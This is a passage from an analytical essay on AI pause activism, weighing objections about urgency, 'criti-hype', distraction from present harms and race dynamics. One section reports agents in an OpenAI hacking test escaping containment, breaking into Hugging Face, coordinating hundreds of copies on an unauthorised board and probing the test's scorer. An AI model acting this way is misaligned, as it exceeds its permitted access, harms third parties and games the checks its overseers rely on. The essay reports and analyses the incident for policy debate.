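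Opponents can also argue that if the danger is thirty years away, a halt could begin in twenty-nine, and people could enjoy the benefits until then. That would require knowing when the danger is a year away, and MIRI expects the date to remain uncertain until superintelligence is imminent or already exists. If MIRI is right, the case for an immediate halt requires only that nobody can rule out that AGI is near. This is a much weaker claim than saying it is near, and an agnostic can accept it. Someone confident that AGI is decades away would reject it, and would reasonably prefer a ban that takes effect only when a specified trigger is met.

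Stop AI's programme depends on AGI being near. The group accepts that a swift move to its lowest computing limit could collapse infrastructure, and argues that this is still better than extinction. Taking that risk is sensible if self-improving AI could start "any moment now", as the group wrote, but terrible if there are twenty years to find a gentler solution. Sit-ins and hunger strikes also depend on a near date, but less so. Reichstadter used the word "emergency", as he had in 2022 when he fasted for 14 days to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Both times he was asking people to treat a slow political problem as one that needed immediate action.

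### What urgency costs a movement

Emergency protest is hard to sustain. Trazzi ended his hunger strike within days, after a fainting episode and on the advice of two doctors, while Reichstadter said he would continue until Amodei met him. A hunger strike can last weeks, but the treaty PauseAI wants could take years to negotiate, and supporters who exhaust their savings or damage their health in the first year will be able to do little in later years.

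Despair can set in sooner. One reader, commenting on extracts from Yudkowsky's TIME article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, described breaking down in tears and compared the feeling to early 2020, just before the lockdowns. The reader also wanted to "shut it all down". *A personal letter on transformative AI*, which also says the world might be about to change radically, describes holding such views without sharing them with loved ones as "strange, and lonely". The leader of PauseAI US worried most about newcomers, who can find timelines very frightening without learning from them what to do.

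Claims tied to a particular year also become outdated, and someone has to remember to remove them. PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* cited Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024, and the page still carried it in January 2026. The absence of AGI in 2024 did not prove Kokotajlo wrong, since a 15% chance meant it probably wouldn't happen, but a group that warned of AGI within months was still quoting a forecast for a year that had ended. Stop AI's press release of July 2025 noted that Altman had alluded to achieving AGI that year, which had about five months left. The group had said in its proposal that if five years went by without AGI, "then that is fine". That may be fine for humanity, but it is less so for the members whom police arrested at OpenAI's doors, and outsiders may not trust the campaign again.

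Leaving out the year does not fully prevent this. The six months in the 2023 letter passed without a pause, and the Future of Life Institute marked the day with a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which cited hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. Capability thresholds can also become outdated. The institute set its threshold at GPT-4, then the most powerful model available, and companies passed it long ago without the disaster that some readers had expected. One forum user discussing Yudkowsky's article had warned that if AI progress continued and nothing very bad happened for a few years, people might assume that the doomsayers had overreacted, and it would be harder to raise the alarm again.

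One supporter of a pause was willing to take that risk personally. The supporter offered to take $10,000 from a sceptic, give it to PauseAI at once and, if humanity was still around at the end of 2027, repay about double, with a house as collateral. The supporter thought $10,000 in 2024 would do PauseAI much more good than $19,000 three years later.

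## The objection that warnings work as hype

Some critics thought that the people who asked AI companies to stop were helping those companies sell AI, though the people asking did not think so. The critics argued that anyone who warns that AI may soon end civilisation is also telling investors, customers and governments that AI is astonishingly powerful, which is what the companies want them to believe.

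The critics call this criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a 2021 essay that VICE later featured on a podcast about AI doom. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, explains that he meant criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) follows the philosopher Adriana Placani in defining hype as misrepresenting and inflating what AI can do.

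Criticism of software sold to read emotions from people's faces shows how criti-hype works. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use the software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. He and the manufacturers disagreed about whether that would be good, but both assumed that the software worked. Research suggests that people don't express emotions uniformly enough for that. A law based on his worry might ban the software at protests but let employers keep using it to reject job applicants. The manufacturers could also cite the senator's alarm as evidence that their product was accurate. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* recommends telling legislators that the product doesn't work.

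Warnings about AGI can follow the same pattern. A company says it will soon build a machine that can do almost any job, and a safety advocate replies that the machine will kill everyone. The advocate draws a different conclusion from the company but accepts its description of the product.

This differs from the objection that warnings feed a race. Critics who fear a race may fully believe that AGI is near, and they worry that the warning will reach people who can act on it, so they might ask a forecaster to speak more quietly. Critics of criti-hype mostly doubt that AGI is near. They worry that the warning will mislead people, and they want somebody to contradict the forecaster in public. When they call a warning criti-hype, they also assume that AGI is not near, which they have to prove. There was evidence against emotion recognition before anyone accused Merkley of spreading hype, but whether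 companies can soon build AGI is in dispute.

### Replies to the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. Three days after the letter appeared, the four replied through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), that its sensible proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype". They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because, they said, such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the software for what its makers do. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate.

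Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, called the letter criti-hype. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they noted that it relied on OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They matched each of the letter's fears with a harm that had already happened. One fear was a flood of propaganda, but the news site CNET had already used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Another was the automation of all jobs, but workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT were already earning less than $2 an hour.

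The hype objection combines four claims:

1. The capabilities that the warnings describe are imaginary.
2. Warnings make AI companies more valuable.
3. Warnings draw attention away from present harms.
4. Warnings lead to rules that protect the biggest companies.

People often make these claims together, but each could be true without the others. A warning about a real danger could still raise a company's share price. A warning could also lead to regulation that ruins the company, even if the danger is imaginary.

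### Whether the capabilities are imaginary

In 2023 the critics had good reason to distrust the letter's evidence. OpenAI had publicised GPT-4's scores on the bar exam and the American medical licensing exam, and Kapoor and Narayanan replied that tests designed for people are a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. An essay in Undark went further, arguing that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it.

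In July 2026, AI agents did get around an attempt to contain them. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

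In his September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's negligence. Millions of software developers use agents every day with little trouble, he wrote, but OpenAI had added dangerous features, removed restrictions and run the agents with poor containment. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would finish the course.

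He may well be right about the negligence, but it explains only why the agents got out, not how they were able to break into another company's systems or organise hundreds of copies of themselves to do so. Anyone who called such systems science fiction in 2023 was wrong, and warning about them was not just repeating a sales pitch.

The attack is much weaker evidence about AGI. Hacking suits current AI because an agent can try thousands of things quickly and see at once which worked. Most cognitive work gives slower and vaguer feedback, so the attack doesn't show that AI can match people at running a school or settling a lawsuit. It also doesn't show that the agents wanted power. They were in a hacking test and went looking for how its scorer worked, which is alarming but far from a plan to take over the world.

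Test scores have the same limitation. One reader told Newport that the best models had scored below 2% in early 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve, and had completely solved it by September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was about half a percent at the test's release in March, and that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the task, but 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Either score is a very large gain in six months, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Another of Newport's readers objected that benchmarks are self-contained checks of knowledge, which reveal little about intelligence.

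A LessWrong critic of *AI 2027* had made a related complaint in 2025. The critic argued that companies use benchmarks to set goals and claim victories over competitors, so a forecaster who treats rising scores as evidence of real usefulness is taking the companies at their word. The critic also thought that nobody knew how much a better coding model would speed up research, and that the scenario's figures were a wild guess. The objection to the figures still has some merit, because much of the evidence that AI now speeds up AI research comes from the companies themselves.

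Newport says the labs have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many key innovations away from it. He calls the idea that AI will find those innovations for them a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have peddled since the 1960s. The idea could still be right despite its age, though nobody has yet shown that it is.

Recent events do less to undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's position. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and object to treating it as a separate species. Their view still allows for a large impact, since electricity changed nearly everything over several decades. A normal technology can also be very dangerous in careless hands. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that AI agents aren't harmless toys, but it doesn't refute the view that society will take decades to absorb them.

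Critics can also doubt a forecast without assuming the forecaster is trying to sell something. Gary Marcus, for example, apparently liked a draft of *AI 2027* while doubting its forecast.

### Whether warnings make AI companies more valuable

The charge that the warnings were marketing became more plausible in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and more than 350 other people signed the one-sentence statement about extinction (Goudarzi, 2023). The essay in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One of its answers was that a company gives up far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by fixing the harm it already does.

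In *Ask Me Anything!*, a study of how ChatGPT became so hyped, Jascha Bareis proposed that predictions of either paradise or apocalypse can help young technology companies attract investors. These companies usually lose money and need venture capital to survive, and investors want a product that might change everything. Bareis examined company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and articles in The New York Times from November 2022 to August 2024. He found that talk of doom was one of four main elements in the hype, along with the presentation of chatbots as sources of knowledge, their uncanny side and the spectacle of competition between technology giants. He did not look at investment figures, so the study does not show whether the hype brought in money.

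Bareis also argued that people who spread hype don't care whether what they say is true. This claim about motives fits some of the people he studied better than others. His list of prominent figures includes Altman, who had a company to finance, but also the researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was writing about these dangers before ChatGPT existed.

Whether a warning raises a company's value depends on what the speaker asks for. Suppose an AI company will be worth V if its technology works and governments allow it. Let p be an investor's estimate of the chance that it works, and r the chance that governments ban it anyway. The company is then worth

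p × (1 − r) × V

Suppose a warning convinces the investor that AI is more powerful than it seemed, raising p from 10% to 12%. If r, the chance of a ban, stays at 5%, the company's value rises by 20%. But if the warning also raises r to 25%, the value falls by about 5%. With these invented numbers, the warning helps the company unless it raises r above about 21%.

The statement Altman signed proposed no policy that would do much to put off investors, so it might have made good advertising. A demand to prohibit superintelligence would make much worse advertising, because an investor who believed the warning and expected governments to adopt the ban would sell. The hype objection is therefore stronger against a chief executive who says his product is terrifying and keeps building it than against a protester who wants the company to close.

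The critic who wrote about *AI 2027*'s benchmarks also read the scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. In the ending where people survive, the American government shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which would benefit any company. But in the ending that *AI 2027* presents as more plausible, OpenBrain's AI kills everyone, including the company's shareholders. Investors could ignore that ending, but it would be an unusual thing to include in a sales pitch. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI in protest, which suggests that he wasn't trying to raise the company's value.

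#### "Doom trolling"

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport accused the labs themselves of using warnings as marketing. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report about AI that might improve itself beyond human control. Newport compared this to Ford publishing a glossy paper to say that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers existed. He called this style of publicity "doom trolling" and thought it was damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people.

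He argued that if the companies really believe their products could destroy humanity, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, in his view, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The dilemma leaves out Amodei's reason for building AI, which is that less careful people would otherwise do it. Newport had this excuse in mind when he wrote about less cautious carmakers, and it sounds absurd coming from Ford. But a rival's burning truck mostly endangers the people near it, whereas the labs are warning that one company's AI could kill everybody, including the customers of a company that stopped. If that is true, one company might achieve little by stopping alone, though it might also achieve more than the labs like to admit. The argument is convenient for people who want to keep building, but they could still believe it sincerely.

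By September Newport had partly changed his mind about the motives. He still thought OpenAI's hopes of a stock market listing might have played a part in the Hugging Face attack. But the more he talked to people connected with the labs, the more he believed that a real commitment to futurist ideas drove their most irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, their warnings are not cynical, although they may still attract investors.

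#### What other sellers say

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril pointed out how unusual the labs' behaviour is. In 1953 American cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He argued that AI executives had found a new strategy of talking up future dangers so that present ones seemed small.

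The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If frightening people were good for business, we would expect more businesses to have tried it, but few had, and most of the biggest technology companies still didn't. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. Nvidia didn't warn of extinction, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

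Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing could answer that a start-up without profits might need to scare people, even if rich companies don't. Altman's record fits this, since he talked about extinction early on but left it out of his big 2024 essay, when OpenAI had plenty of investors. But he may also have changed his mind, or come to fear regulation more as he had more to lose. His public statements alone can't show which explanation is right.

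A seller's motives don't make a claim false. A locksmith profits from talking about burglary, but a sensible customer judges the risk by checking the burglary figures rather than the locksmith's character.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

The worry about distraction predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from August 2022, quotes one expert who thought stories about AGI were easy to talk about because they were so vivid, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere. After the 2023 letter, this became many critics' main complaint. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the letter's hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

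Some of these critics did not dismiss the long-term danger. Narayanan called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", but Techdirt quoted a tweet in which he described them as valid long-term concerns that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" to draw attention away from present harms. That objection would still apply if every prediction in the letter came true.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all from the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's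 survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style differences would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. The table shows the estimated effect on that concern. The p-values allow for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

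| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
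| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

One result out of six points toward distraction, and it narrowly misses significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran a larger experiment a few weeks later and did not replicate the effect. The only clearly significant result points the other way. People who read about extinction in the first experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

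This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. But many critics were worried about institutions. Although a person can fear both deepfakes and extinction, a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon discussing extinction has to postpone discussing deepfakes. The participants also read five headlines only once, and years of such coverage might affect them differently.

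Kayser-Bril gave the European Commission as an example. A 2021 Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society, but in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events show that existential risk had reached the agenda, but not that it displaced other concerns, because companies and governments that disliked the Act had reasons to weaken it whether or not anyone talked about extinction. Testing for displacement would require comparing how much time, money and legislation went to present harms before and after 2023.

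Vinsel made a similar complaint about academics in a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. He criticised researchers who deplore the harms of technology and then study whichever new product is most hyped, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. If he is right, people who never warn about extinction can also neglect present harms.

### Whether warnings favour rules that protect the biggest companies

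Fear can help large companies by making secrecy and concentration look responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that OpenAI had cited the danger of propaganda as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. They expected the 2023 letter to encourage companies to lock their models down further, which would make it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. After the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued more broadly in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

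Strict rules can also keep out competitors. If a licence to train large models cost $20 million in testing and legal fees, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank couldn't afford to apply. A large company might therefore welcome regulation that it finds annoying but can survive.

Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the best-known bill of this kind, California's SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped to draft the bill. It would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction were a plan to obtain regulation that would help them.

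Kayser-Bril's version of the charge could still be true. He thinks the companies wanted politicians to believe that only the makers of AI could control it, and so to trust voluntary promises. A company with that aim would sign a statement about extinction and then oppose a binding law on the same subject, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But this version accuses only the companies. The people who wrote SB 1047 wanted a binding law, and their warnings served the companies' interests only to the extent that they failed to get one.

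The six-month pause would have narrowed OpenAI's lead but also protected its position, because rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 but not overtaken it. Kayser-Bril noted that none of the executives who signed the letter stopped building models, and suspected that they had another purpose. The letter asked all labs to stop together, so signatories who carried on when nobody else stopped were not strictly breaking a promise, though carrying on hardly suggests deep alarm.

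Concern about present harms can serve a company too. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative predictions about its capabilities. At the time, Meta was building large models and opposing SB 1047. A company's interest in stressing discrimination and deepfakes does not make those harms unimportant, and the same reasoning should apply to extinction.

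Both camps also want AI companies to be more open. "Stochastic Parrots" called for companies to disclose how they build their models, and Kokotajlo and Dean Ball later called for them to tell the public when they saw a major new capability. Rules like these would give large companies little protection from competitors. They would also help with the problem Vinsel identified, because safety advocates who could cite independent tests would not have to rely on the seller's description of the product.

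## Does public talk of near AGI speed up the race?

Even an honest warning without hype can bring AGI closer. The researchers who stayed silent in 2017 feared this attention hazard. Talk of AGI could speed up the race by inspiring people to start or join AI companies, attracting investors, or persuading governments to compete. There is good evidence that such talk inspired founders, but nearly all of it comes from before 2016. The evidence on investors is thin. Governments have adopted the language of a race, though AI companies seem to have influenced this more than safety advocates did.

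### Founders and staff

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Afterwards Hassabis asked Thiel for money, and Thiel offered him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had learned from Yudkowsky's blog posts that AGI might threaten humanity's survival, and he invested in DeepMind the following year. He later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

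The philosopher Émile Torres tells this history in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, and concludes that without the summit DeepMind might not have started when it did. That seems right. Torres also thinks there would probably be no AGI race without the "doomers", which is much harder to show. Hassabis and Legg already cared about AGI when they came to speak at the summit. They needed money, and in 2010 very few rich people took the subject seriously. If Hassabis and Legg would otherwise have needed another year to find a backer, the summit brought DeepMind forward by a year.

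The best-known evidence on OpenAI is Sam Altman's post of 3 February 2023, which said that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of opinions that respectable people will discuss), and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced this wording. Torres's lightly edited version also includes a line in which Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

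Altman's post was at least partly a taunt. Two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming demise, and the newsletter described the post as Altman firing back. Thanking Yudkowsky for speeding up AGI was also likely to annoy him. The claim that he had done more than anyone to speed it up is therefore weak evidence, but Altman's specific claims are more credible. Thiel's investment supports what Altman said about DeepMind, and Altman was in a position to know why he and his partners had started OpenAI. Even the remark about the Nobel Prize may have been half serious, since later that month Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early AGI would be safer.

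There is also some evidence that the warnings drew people into AI work. Torres quotes a New York Times article reporting that effective altruists "beat the drum so loudly" about the dangers of AGI that many young people went to work in the field, and that every major lab showed some of the movement's influence. But many of those recruits took up safety research, and nobody seems to have counted how many went on to make models more capable.

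Tallinn, Altman and Amodei had all heard about the danger and said they took it seriously. The silent researchers had feared a somewhat different person, an outsider who hears that AGI is near, ignores the danger and sees an opportunity. Torres suggests that many people who take the danger seriously assumed somebody would build AGI anyway and thought it had better be them. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company four months later. So a warning can lead someone to join the race even if he fully believes it, and stressing the danger more heavily might not prevent this.

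Some people think the recruitment did more good than harm. One forum commenter argued that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from companies such as Microsoft and Facebook that had given safety little thought, and that DeepMind and OpenAI were better leaders. No one can check this, and it looks less persuasive now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

The evidence on founders is a weak guide to the effect of the warnings of 2022 to 2025. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his friends were among the few people talking about AGI, so an investor who didn't hear about it from them might not have heard about it at all. They were also mostly promoting the idea that AGI was possible and important, and Yudkowsky had named no year, so the early history is evidence of what talk of AGI could do but not much evidence of what a near date does. By the time *AI 2027* came out, any ambitious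 engineer could learn both the idea and a date from Altman's blog. A better test would be to ask people who founded AI companies after 2022 what first convinced them that AGI was near, and to check their answers against emails from the time, because founders may prefer to remember reaching that view on their own.

### Investors

Tallinn's case shows that a safety advocate's writing can lead someone to fund an AI company. For the later warnings, the closest thing to a direct link is Aschenbrenner's investment fund, whose investors were presumably betting on his forecast. But when an investor buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only if a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later.

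Kokotajlo worried that labs would quote *AI 2027* to investors. Nobody seems to have published an investor presentation that quotes it, but investors rarely show such documents to outsiders, so the lack of a published example is weak evidence that labs have not done this.

The dates also give little support to the idea that the essays set off the spending. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI by June 2023, a year before *Situational Awareness*. If the rumours Aschenbrenner repeated about a $100 billion training cluster were accurate, companies were making plans on that scale before he published. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, in January 2025, seven months after *Situational Awareness* and three months after Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. *AI 2027* came out more than two months after the announcement, so it can't have caused the project.

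*Situational Awareness* could have contributed to Stargate, since it was published first. But ChatGPT, which came before both, had already shown investors that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot and that some would pay for it, which is reason enough to build data centres. It also helped to convince forecasters that AGI was near. ChatGPT could therefore explain why spending on data centres and forecasts of near AGI increased together, even if no investor had read a forecast.

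*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that Stargate shows how hype about AGI turns into industrial infrastructure, which its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. That describes how people defended the project once it existed, but it doesn't show what investors would have done if everyone had described the same product as advanced office software. They might have spent less, because $500 billion would have been hard to justify, but the companies' own promises about AGI would explain that difference at least as well as the warnings do.

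Internal documents could answer part of this question, and a few have become public. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a move by the company would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison posted the passage in July 2026. The email doesn't concern safety advocates, but it shows the kind of reasoning about funding that people put in writing. An investment committee's memo that cited *Situational Awareness* as a reason for buying a stake in a lab would be much better evidence than any comparison of dates.

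Without such memos, a researcher could compare investors who met a forecaster with similar investors who did not. Suppose that firms invited to a briefing on *AI 2027* raised the share of new money they put into AI from 10% to 18%, while similar firms that were not invited raised theirs from 10% to 16%. The effect of the briefing is then

(18 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 2

percentage points, although someone who looked only at the invited firms would have credited it with eight. The organisers would need to choose the guests at random, because firms that ask to hear about AGI are probably keener on it already. No study of this kind seems to exist, so the effect of warnings on investment could be anything from nothing to something fairly large. A large effect seems unlikely, given how much money was moving before the best-known forecasts appeared.

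### Washington

Talk of an AI race between countries is older than the public warnings about near AGI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that Putin's view had become common in the world's capitals and that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes.

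Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave the original warning about this language. They accepted that it partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and countries were announcing ambitious goals. But they examined talk of a race as a risk separate from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they identified included corner-cutting and a greater chance of conflict. They finished the paper in November 2017, when safety researchers were advising one another not to discuss timelines. So that silence did not keep governments from talking about a race, although officials then talked about AI in general and hardly ever about AGI.

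In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority.

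The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project and compared it to the making of the atomic bomb. People who discussed the report on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether he was responsible. One thought he had probably been influential. Another pointed out that Ivanka Trump had shared *Situational Awareness* with her followers, and suspected this might matter more than the commission. A third objected that the background work had begun before he was involved. When asked which earlier work by safety advocates had argued for an arms race, participants pointed mainly to export controls on advanced chips, which many people in AI policy supported. One called the controls "a declaration of hostility" that made sense only to someone who thought an arms race was coming anyway.

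If that participant is right, some safety advocates encouraged the rivalry by supporting a policy, separately from anything they published about when AGI might arrive. But the commission could have reached its conclusion without that support or those publications. It exists to study competition with China, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Someone could believe that without having read Aschenbrenner. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison most Americans would think of for a huge secret technology programme.

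The commission's drafts and its staff's emails would help show whether Aschenbrenner prompted the proposal for an AGI programme. He didn't if the proposal was already in a draft from the spring of 2024, but he probably did if it first appeared that summer with his essays in the footnotes.

It is also doubtful that the recommendation itself achieved much. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that the commission's view was gaining influence but had not yet significantly affected American military or industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require racing to superintelligence. In 2026 private companies were still building the most capable models, mostly in competition with one another.

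In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In a passage quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, it says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan calls for removing barriers to innovation and cutting red tape. It also compares the contest to the space race. An article in Lawfare criticised this comparison, arguing that AI has no moment like planting a flag on the Moon, after which one side has won.

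This is race rhetoric, and it came with a policy of moving faster. But the opening lines are about market share, standards and military strength, and would make sense to someone who thought AGI was fifty years away. If fear of near AGI had driven the plan, we might expect it to open with that fear.

Technology companies are a more likely influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based partly on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how they promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance. Given his opposition to such regulation, he can hardly have been repeating the advocates' message. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI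 has also used the race with China to argue against copyright rules.

The story of an AI race has helped people who wanted less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it persuaded both parties that regulation must not slow America down, though Democrats tended to add that good rules can help innovation. One House Republican told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence".

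The line between companies and safety advocates isn't always clear. Altman and Amodei have both warned of catastrophe and said that democracies must get to AGI before China does. Alexandr Wang was among the technology executives who had argued for years that America must beat China at all costs. In November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he warned in an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" that people might lose control of AI. Aschenbrenner made both arguments in one work. If an official remembers only one of these arguments, it may well be the one about China, because it fits what the government was already doing.

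American officials turned toward racing during the years of public warnings, and at least one official body named AGI as the goal. It is much less clear that warnings from people who wanted AI to slow down contributed to this. The strongest case that a safety advocate contributed concerns Aschenbrenner, who was calling for a race.

### What China was aiming for

A race to AGI between countries requires China to take part. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage, apparently from a later assessment by Ó hÉigeartaigh, stating that the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argued that its stronger versions come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He thought the real race to AGI was among companies, most of them American.

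More recent work mostly agrees. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Two of them had also doubted that a race was under way in *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent judgements. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes China as competing mainly to spread AI through its economy. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, for instance, and dominates the supply of open-source models. Participants in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's predictions added that Chinese AI companies spend far less than American ones, and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chipmakers. Beijing would probably be buying every chip it could get if it expected AGI in two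 years.

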